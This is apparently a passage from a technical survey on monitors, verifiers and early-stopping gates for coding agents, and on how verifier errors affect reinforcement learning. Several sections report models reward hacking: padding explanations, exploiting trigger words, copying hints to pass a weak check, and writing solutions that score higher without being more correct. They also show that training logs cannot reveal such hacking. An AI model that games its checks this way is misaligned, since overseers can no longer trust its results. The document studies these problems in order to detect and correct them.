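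Checking more steps can make results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the score-only version solved 72.3 percent when it checked 0.5 percent of steps, but only 67.2 percent when it checked every step. The agent alone solved 68.5 percent. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model learned from clearly different actions, whereas an agent's own candidates may differ only subtly. Such a model could spot a poor action but still choose badly among three similar ones.

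### Stopping whole runs

StopLoss applies a reject-early gate to the run itself. Its monitor checks the run at the fifth tool step and at every third step after that. Each time, it receives the step count and the agent's last three actions with their results, but no description of the task. It can therefore detect that an agent is struggling, but it has little basis for judging whether a patch fixes the right problem.

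To train the monitor, Liang and colleagues labelled excerpts from finished runs on 4,867 tasks. Every excerpt from a failed run was labelled "abort". Excerpts from successful runs were labelled "continue", or "deliver" for the last two steps. The labels are noisy because even correct early steps are labelled "abort" if the run later failed. The monitor's failure score is the probability it assigns to "abort", averaged over five trained copies. A check costs about 0.02 cents because the monitor writes no text.

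Stopping runs always lowers the bill, so Liang and colleagues measure the *cost per retained solve*:

(agent's cost until each run stops or finishes + monitor's cost) ÷ successful runs that the monitor lets finish

When the monitor cuts off a run that would have succeeded, the money already spent on that run still counts toward the cost per solve, even though the run no longer produces a solve. Suppose the monitor avoids a fraction g of the agent's cost, adds a fraction m for its own checks, and stops a fraction r of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solve is then multiplied by (1 − g + m)/(1 − r), so the monitor lowers it only if g > m + r.

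| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | −30.6% |

The third row shows a weakness of cost per retained solve as a measure. It fell by a quarter, even though more than half of the runs the monitor stopped would have succeeded, because spending fell by about 45 percent and solved tasks by only 28 percent. Letting every run finish would recover the 40 lost solves, at about 1.6 times the usual cost per solved task. A developer who values a solved task at more than that would be worse off using the monitor.

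Liang and colleagues set Luna's threshold to stop at most 5 percent of successful runs, based on 90 successful runs from another set of tasks. They used each run's highest score because one high score is enough to end a run. Sampling error from so few runs could plausibly explain a true loss rate of about 10 percent, but not the 28 percent seen on SWE-bench Pro. They note that successful runs on Pro are longer, which gives the monitor more chances to stop them, and that the scores may also have shifted.

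### What a stricter threshold costs

Liang and colleagues fixed one threshold for each agent, so their results don't show how the savings would change with another. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of successful runs they aimed to keep, though with small agents that played a text-based crafting game or shopped in a simulated store. Their monitor reads the agent model's internal activations during the first six rounds. In the best result on the crafting game, it saved 60.2 percent of generated tokens when the target was to keep 90 percent of successful runs. Raising the target to 95 percent, which halved the permitted loss, reduced the saving by about a quarter, to 45.0 percent.

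A stricter guarantee also takes more data to verify. Ruan and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 149 successful runs to show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor keeps 98 percent of such runs, even if it stops none of the 149. For 99 percent, the minimum is 299.

For coding agents, Wang and colleagues used a strict threshold to save tokens and a looser one to find runs worth restarting. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, a monitor allowed to stop 5 percent of successful runs saved 20.4 percent of tokens. When the monitor was allowed to stop 25 percent, the agent restarted each stopped task without the old conversation but could apply the code edits from the stopped run. This raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6 to 71.8 percent. Restarting without access to those edits gave 66.8 percent, barely making up for the successes the monitor had cut off.

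The restarts improved accuracy but used more tokens than they saved. At an intermediate limit of 10 percent, three agents' accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher than without the monitor, but they used 20.5 to 36.9 percent more tokens.

### Comparing unfinished attempts with each other

A monitor with a fixed threshold needs scores that are comparable across tasks, but group-relative training needs only the differences between attempts at the same task. Contextual Early Reward, a method from *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses these differences to assign rewards without running the final tests. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, each stopped after 40 turns. A judge scores all eight against the same weighted rubric, which might include whether the agent found the relevant code or tested its edit. The reward for each attempt is its score minus the group's average.

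Suppose that attempt i would succeed with probability vᵢ if it continued, and that the judge's score is too high by the same amount b for every attempt in the group. Then sᵢ = vᵢ + b, the average score is also too high by b, and the error cancels:

sᵢ − s̄ = (vᵢ + b) − (v̄ + b) = vᵢ − v̄

For example, suppose three attempts have true chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the judge scores them 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95. Each score is 0.15 too high, but the differences from the average are still −0.3, 0 and +0.3. The same error could make StopLoss end good runs by raising every score toward the threshold.

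Errors that differ between attempts don't cancel. If the judge overrates the first attempt because it contains many tests, and gives it 0.80 instead of 0.35, the differences become 0, −0.15 and +0.15. Training then discourages the second attempt, even though it is more likely to succeed than the first. Averaging over many groups reduces random errors of this kind, but as Yao and colleagues point out, it can't remove a bias that favours the same behaviour across tasks.

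They trained Qwen3.5-9B using three separate splits of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 44.5 percent of test tasks before training, 49.7 percent after training on complete runs with real test results, and 51.6 percent after training with early rewards. Training with early rewards also used 52.7 percent fewer tokens, including the judge's. In another comparison, the agent finished its runs and received real test results, but training used only the first 40 steps. This version solved 49.8 percent, so shortening the training text does not explain the gain.

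More of the groups may simply have been useful. With real tests, 34.3 percent of groups had identical rewards and taught the model nothing, while the judge found no usable difference in only 9.9 percent. The 1.9-point lead is less certain than the saving, because the reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs. The saving also excludes the work of preparing the rubrics, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote by comparing earlier runs that the agent had completed and the researchers had tested.

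When two attempts ended with different test results, the judge had ranked the better one higher only 60.9 percent of the time. Some disagreements with the tests may be the judge's mistakes, and others may come from attempts that were going well at turn 40 and failed later.

Yao and colleagues also used the method to choose among attempts without training. The agent extends promising attempts by 20 steps at a time, the judge ranks them, and the agent finishes only the final choice. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, choosing after one round of 20 steps solved 64.8 percent of tasks. The best method that judged eight finished attempts solved 63.4 percent and used more than six times as many tokens. With Qwen3.6-27B, matching the best such method saved only about 26 percent of the tokens. It took 40 steps, and by then only 98 of the 500 tasks had no finished candidate.

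### Errors that only an unfinished run allows

Any check can misread an agent's work, but a check on an unfinished run also has to predict what the agent will do next. In one of the runs that StopLoss wrongly stopped, the agent was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal at step 20. The failure score was 0.955, but the agent later solved the task. In another run, the agent's own tests passed and it was ready to submit. The failure score never rose above 0.55, but the patch failed.

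Errors are common in runs that succeed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. The agent completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where it recovered from every error, and in 20.6 percent of those where it recovered from none. When a monitor detects the first error, it is too early to know whether the agent will recover.

The longer a check waits for clearer evidence of failure, the less it saves by ending the run. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators traced 1,184 failed runs by terminal-based coding agents. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no visible sign of failure until about step 16. "Beyond recovery" means only that the agent did not recover in the recorded run, so a different continuation might have succeeded.

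Stopping early because a run looks finished carries the opposite risk. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026; a different group from iCoder's developers) tested a rule that submits a patch once the same version has passed the agent's own tests twice. On 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23 percent and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1 percentage point, although the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The loss depends on what the agent would have done with the extra time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later edits broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

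Once a rule stops a live run, nobody can find out whether the run would have recovered. An engineer can audit a finished attempt that a verifier rejected, but a stopped run has no final patch to test. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by letting every run finish, then replaying the commands and testing the patch at each point where a rule would have stopped the run. Replay is valid as long as the rule only ends runs or picks an earlier patch, and doesn't influence the agent beforehand. They estimate that detecting a 2-point change in the solve rate takes 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with separate live runs.

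However, old recordings can't show how a retrained agent would behave. A developer who keeps a monitor running during training would need the random audits described earlier, which here means letting some flagged runs finish and spending the full compute on them.

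## What the gate's errors do to the model being trained

Training a model on a gate's verdicts changes the attempts that the gate later checks. The harm from the gate's errors depends on how often they occur and whether the model can learn to cause them.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-pass rate of the whole evaluation, gate included, and b its false-failure rate. Suppose that the errors are random, so that every bad attempt has the same chance a of passing and every good attempt has the same chance b of failing. Good attempts then earn an average reward of 1 − b, and bad ones earn an average of a. A perfect verifier would put them 1 apart, but here the difference is only:

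J = 1 − a − b

Write r* for an attempt's true reward, 1 or 0, and m for the share of good attempts in its group. The attempt's expected reward is a + J·r*, and the group's expected average is a + J·m. Group-relative training subtracts the average from the reward, so a cancels:

(a + J·r*) − (a + J·m) = J(r* − m)

The average update therefore points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards, but is only J times as large. If J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about correctness. If J is negative, training favours bad attempts. The table applies the formula to the invented example from the section on cost and error rates.

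| Rule | False-pass rate | False-failure rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine check alone | 10% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Reject-early gate, independent errors | 4% | 10.8% | 0.85 |
| Reject-early gate, same bad attempts fool both checks | 10% | 10.8% | 0.79 |
| Appeal gate | 46% | 0.2% | 0.54 |

If the two checks' errors are independent, the reject-early gate slightly strengthens the training signal, because it prevents more false passes than it adds false failures. A correlation of about 0.22 between the checks' verdicts on bad attempts is enough to cancel this advantage.

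The derivation covers only the subtraction of the group's average. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which adds a further factor, as Gupta and Joshi note. In a large group, the two factors together equal the correlation between the true and observed rewards. If p is the success rate and p′ = a + Jp is the share of attempts that pass, this is:

J × √[p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′))]

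At a success rate of 30 percent, the result is 0.79 for the fine check alone and 0.86 for the gate with independent errors. At 5 percent, the results are 0.51 and 0.67, respectively. False passes weaken the signal most when the model seldom succeeds, because most passes are then false, while false failures do the most harm when the model usually succeeds.

Dividing by the spread also cancels the obvious correction. A developer who knew both error rates could replace each observed reward r with (r − a)/J, which equals the true reward on average. But Cai and colleagues point out that this leaves the update unchanged, because GRPO's centring and rescaling of each group cancel both the subtraction of a and the division by J. Their corrections therefore set each attempt's weight in the update directly.

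Random errors also create updates where there should be none. If all eight attempts at a task are bad, a correct verifier gives the model nothing to learn from. But with a false-pass rate of 10 percent, 57 percent of such groups contain at least one false pass, and with a rate of 4 percent, 28 percent do. GRPO treats each false pass like a real success. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, but they add noise to training.

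### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) defend noisy rewards in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. In their code experiments, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, they inverted the verdicts for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 15 percent of groups inverted, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the run without errors. Lv and colleagues, also covered in the survey, inverted the rewards for 40 percent of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. If a model can learn almost as much from a verifier this inaccurate, a much better one may not be worth the expense.

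The tolerance has limits even when the errors are random. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10 percent of individual verdicts instead of whole groups, the loss was 3.0 to 4.7 points. The spurious updates described above may explain the difference, because inverting individual verdicts can split a unanimous group, while inverting all of them leaves it unanimous. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 30 percent of questions, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

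Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. They call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. On arithmetic tasks, they trained models with verifiers that accepted wrong answers containing a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

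The damage depended on how much a trigger improved an attempt's standing in its group and on how often the model used the trigger before training. A trigger that appears in one attempt out of a hundred adds at most one percentage point to the false-pass rate, so J is still close to 1 when training begins, but training can then make the trigger common.

Both groups find that random errors mostly slow learning or reduce accuracy somewhat. They disagree about how much a developer can learn from a measured error rate. The rate is a fair guide when a researcher injects errors at random, but a real checker usually errs for a reason and will misjudge similar answers again. One experiment by Plesner and colleagues seems to fit this view. Training levelled off at a reward of 0.704 with a real 4-billion-parameter model as verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one, though the smaller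 verifier may simply have made more mistakes.

Some systematic false passes do little harm. In another experiment in the survey, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on held-out problems. Still, the evidence Gupta and Joshi collected from 58 studies mostly supports Egashira and colleagues' claim that whether the model can exploit an error predicts the outcome better than the error rate does.

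The type of gate determines which errors a model can exploit. An exploit must get past both checks in a reject-early gate but only one in an appeal gate, as with the opening brace that fooled a weak math reviewer. Systematic false failures also shape what the model learns. If DeepTravel's coarse check always rejected good plans that lacked a backup, the agent would learn to add backups whether or not travellers wanted them.

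Error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but 17 percent from a stronger one. If it also rejected 10 percent of correct answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. A J measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of J later in training.

### Over-accepting and over-rejecting

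*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true reward of every attempt, which isn't possible in most training experiments. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is highest when the model names every feature needed to explain the decision and no irrelevant ones.

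They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact verifier and with seven degraded ones. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results for one setting, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | What it does | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Scores explanations correctly | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the current rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
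| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read the explanation | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Can't distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
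| Recall only | Rewards relevant features and ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example it named eight features when three had determined the decision. A list that long is almost always sufficient, so the verifier's score rose to 0.94 while the true reward fell. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every attempt gave the right decision, so rewards within a group were identical and 137 of the 150 steps gave the model no learning signal.

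The verifier with outdated rules scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low but did no measurable harm, because it ranked them almost correctly and group-relative training depends mainly on the ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They found that the loss was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that produced an update. For the same product, optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, which score them too low.

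The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. In a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten repeat runs of that implementation, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, versus 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

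Pessimistic verifiers can also harm the model. The one with 30 percent noise left the model about as bad as the sufficiency verifier did, although it took more ranking errors to do that much damage. The experiment still gives some support to accepting more false failures in exchange for fewer false passes, as a reject-early gate does.

Studies of random errors disagree about whether false passes or false failures are worse. In code experiments by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, two noisy runs both had a J of 0.3. The run with mostly false passes scored 14.6 and the one with mostly false failures scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 for training without errors. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), whom Arunkumar and colleagues cite, found false failures more damaging on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Dividing by the group's spread could explain the conflict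 if the model solved few of the code tasks and most of the math problems, but the experiments also differed in other ways that might explain it.

### What the training log can't show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training log alone can't generally reveal reward hacking. Suppose two training runs have the same model, tasks, verifier and random numbers, but every response the verifier accepts is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the model receives the same updates and the logs are identical. No program that reads only the log can tell the runs apart, even if the log contains every response, probability and gradient.

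Even if we know that some accepted responses are wrong, the log doesn't record which ones, so no rule based on it can be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without reducing correct ones. If the accepted responses that are wrong were the correct ones, and vice versa, the log would be the same, and a rule that had suppressed wrong answers would suppress correct ones instead.

A person reading the log may recognise an opening brace as a worthless answer, using knowledge about correctness that the verifier didn't have. A fine check adds such knowledge too, since it can expose bad attempts that passed the coarse check. But the proof also applies to the gate as a whole, and the log doesn't reveal bad attempts that passed both checks.

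Moya and colleagues also analyse when wrong responses become a larger share of those accepted. One cause is that an update favouring correct responses over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. The other is that more of the reward comes from accepted errors as their share grows, which reinforces the growth. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10 percent of accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30 percent were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The reject-early gate in the invented example roughly halves the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which should help, although the simulation's figures won't carry over to other tasks.

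Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses and use the results to correct training:

1. An auditor determines which of the sampled responses are really wrong.
2. The training program calculates the change to the model's weights that would make those wrong responses less likely.
3. It removes the part of this change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then adds the rest to the normal update.

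The third step is needed because suppressing wrong responses can also suppress correct ones that resemble them. If the acceptance rate keeps rising at its normal pace while accepted errors become less common, correct responses must replace them.

Moya and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits and was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned a reward. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction, 97.2 percent were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2 percent when only a quarter were.

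This was a favourable test because the prompts pointed to one way of cheating, and even a small audit would find many examples of it. Audits could miss a rarer exploit. The proof also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. A reject-early gate usually violates the second assumption. When it does, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, because the model may also stop producing the correct answers that the gate rejects.

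In the invented example, the gate accepts 296 of 1,000 attempts, so auditing a quarter of them adds 74 judgments, on top of any audits of rejected attempts.

### Learning only from failures

Developers can also change how the model learns from the verdicts. When a check can prove an attempt wrong but not right, it makes sense to trust only the failures. Xu and colleagues, whose measurements of one-sided checks appear in the first section, developed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) for this situation. NOPO makes failed attempts less likely and never directly rewards an attempt for passing.

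Failures don't tell the model what to do instead, so NOPO limits their influence in two ways. First, it weights each failure by the share of attempts in its group that passed. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the other 12 have a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is 0, because the model has produced no plausible alternative. Second, NOPO pushes less hard against an attempt as it becomes less likely. For an attempt y, let Δ be log π(y) − log π₀(y), where π is its probability under the current model and π₀ its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss before weighting is:

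(2/β) × log(1 + exp(βΔ))

The slope of this loss is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and approaches 0 as the current model becomes less likely to produce the attempt. The constant β controls how quickly it falls.

Xu and colleagues trained two models on code, logic and math tasks with incomplete checks and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, NOPO raised this rate from 46.9 to 52.9 percent for the smaller model and from 44.9 to 52.1 percent for the larger one. GRPO raised it to 48.9 and 48.3 percent, respectively.

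The results are quite different when the model has only one attempt. The table shows the percentage of problems the smaller model solved on two programming benchmarks.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 50.9 |

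When the model had only one attempt at each problem, training with NOPO barely improved its results on CodeContests and made them slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. NOPO seems to keep a wider range of solutions available without making the model choose the right one more often. That is useful if a later check can pick out the correct program, but an agent that gets one attempt would do better with GRPO, despite the false passes in GRPO's rewards.

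NOPO also needs a check that catches many failures. GRPO beat it at 16 attempts in only one of ten comparisons, on math with the larger model, where the check flagged just 9 percent of wrong solutions.

With a reject-early gate, NOPO would let a developer skip the fine check and train on the coarse check alone. This is safest when the coarse check tests a condition that every good response must meet. NOPO would work badly with a strict model judge, because every update would come from rejections, and some of those would be wrong.

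### Scoring steps only when every attempt fails

When every attempt in a group has the wrong final answer, *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tells the attempts apart by training on scores from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a math solution. If at least one attempt has the right final answer, *VeriGate* ignores the step scores.

Each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of the steps after it. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has sums of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. VeriGate subtracts the average sum over all steps in the group and divides by the spread, then makes steps above the average more likely and steps below it less likely. The model can therefore learn from a good start even if the solution goes wrong later. If step scores are never negative, long solutions get larger sums simply because they have more steps,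 which may be a drawback.

The experiments include versions without the gate, which makes them unusually informative. The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy averaged over six math benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, always used | 10.0 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7 |
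| VeriGate's step rewards, always used | 21.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards, used only when every attempt fails | 27.8 |

Using step scores all the time was worse than not using them at all. When the product of the step scores was the only reward, the model learned to write solutions that scored higher without getting more answers right. Using the scores only for groups with no correct answer removed most of the harm, even with the cruder reward.

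The improvement over GRPO is 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues' headline figures, about 20 and 12 percent, are larger because they are averages of relative gains. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 percent. The average gain on the other five is 1.1 points.

VeriGate also relies on the step scores where they are least reliable. The scores separated correct from incorrect solutions fairly well on MATH-500, but much less well on harder problems, where groups with no correct answer are most common. VeriGate saves less computation on harder problems too. Before training, all attempts failed on 46 percent of problems in the MATH training set and on 83 percent in the harder DAPO-MATH set, so the step scorer would run on most of the harder problems.

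The same rule could suit DeepTravel. The turn-level verifier would run on failed plans only when all eight plans for a request had failed. This would lose part of the gate's saving, but the agent could learn from requests that it currently has to put aside and retry.

### Tolerating one partial miss

A rubric with several mandatory criteria can reject good work because of one small grading error. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a more forgiving rule to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones, each scored from 0 to 1. A response gets a reward of 0 in either of two cases:

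- It scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion.
- It scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.

Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores, unless the response breaks a format rule. One partly met essential criterion lowers this sum but doesn't remove the reward. Additional criteria can't make up for a serious failure on an essential one.

The tolerance makes a large difference when grading errors only lower full credit to partial credit. In the earlier example with five mandatory criteria, a 2 percent chance of a grading error on each caused 9.6 percent of good responses to fail. If all those errors were of this kind, the more forgiving rule would reject just 0.4 percent, because the grader would have to make at least two mistakes on the same response. A good response still fails if the grader wrongly gives any criterion a 0.

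The scores also depend on the rest of the group, because Yu and colleagues stretch them to make differences between responses clearer. Suppose the threshold used for stretching is 0.5 and three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on an essential criterion. After stretching, their scores are 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle response now fails even though its original score was above 0.5, so the tolerance is less generous than it first appears.

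Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on each of three datasets and compared their method with rewards based only on the final answer. The models trained with their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for those trained with final-answer rewards. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5. The improvement is consistent across datasets, but it can't be credited to the tolerance for partial misses, because the method also uses more detailed criteria, stretched scores and a specially trained grader.

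That grader uses a language model to extract a value from the response, and a program then compares the value with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value or the image, so it can't fill in an answer that the response never gave. When Yu and colleagues removed these restrictions, accuracy on ordinary responses fell only slightly, from 95.0 to 94.6 percent. But the false-pass rate rose from 11.5 to 15.7 percent on responses without a final answer, and from 18.0 to 22.4 percent on responses designed to fool the grader.
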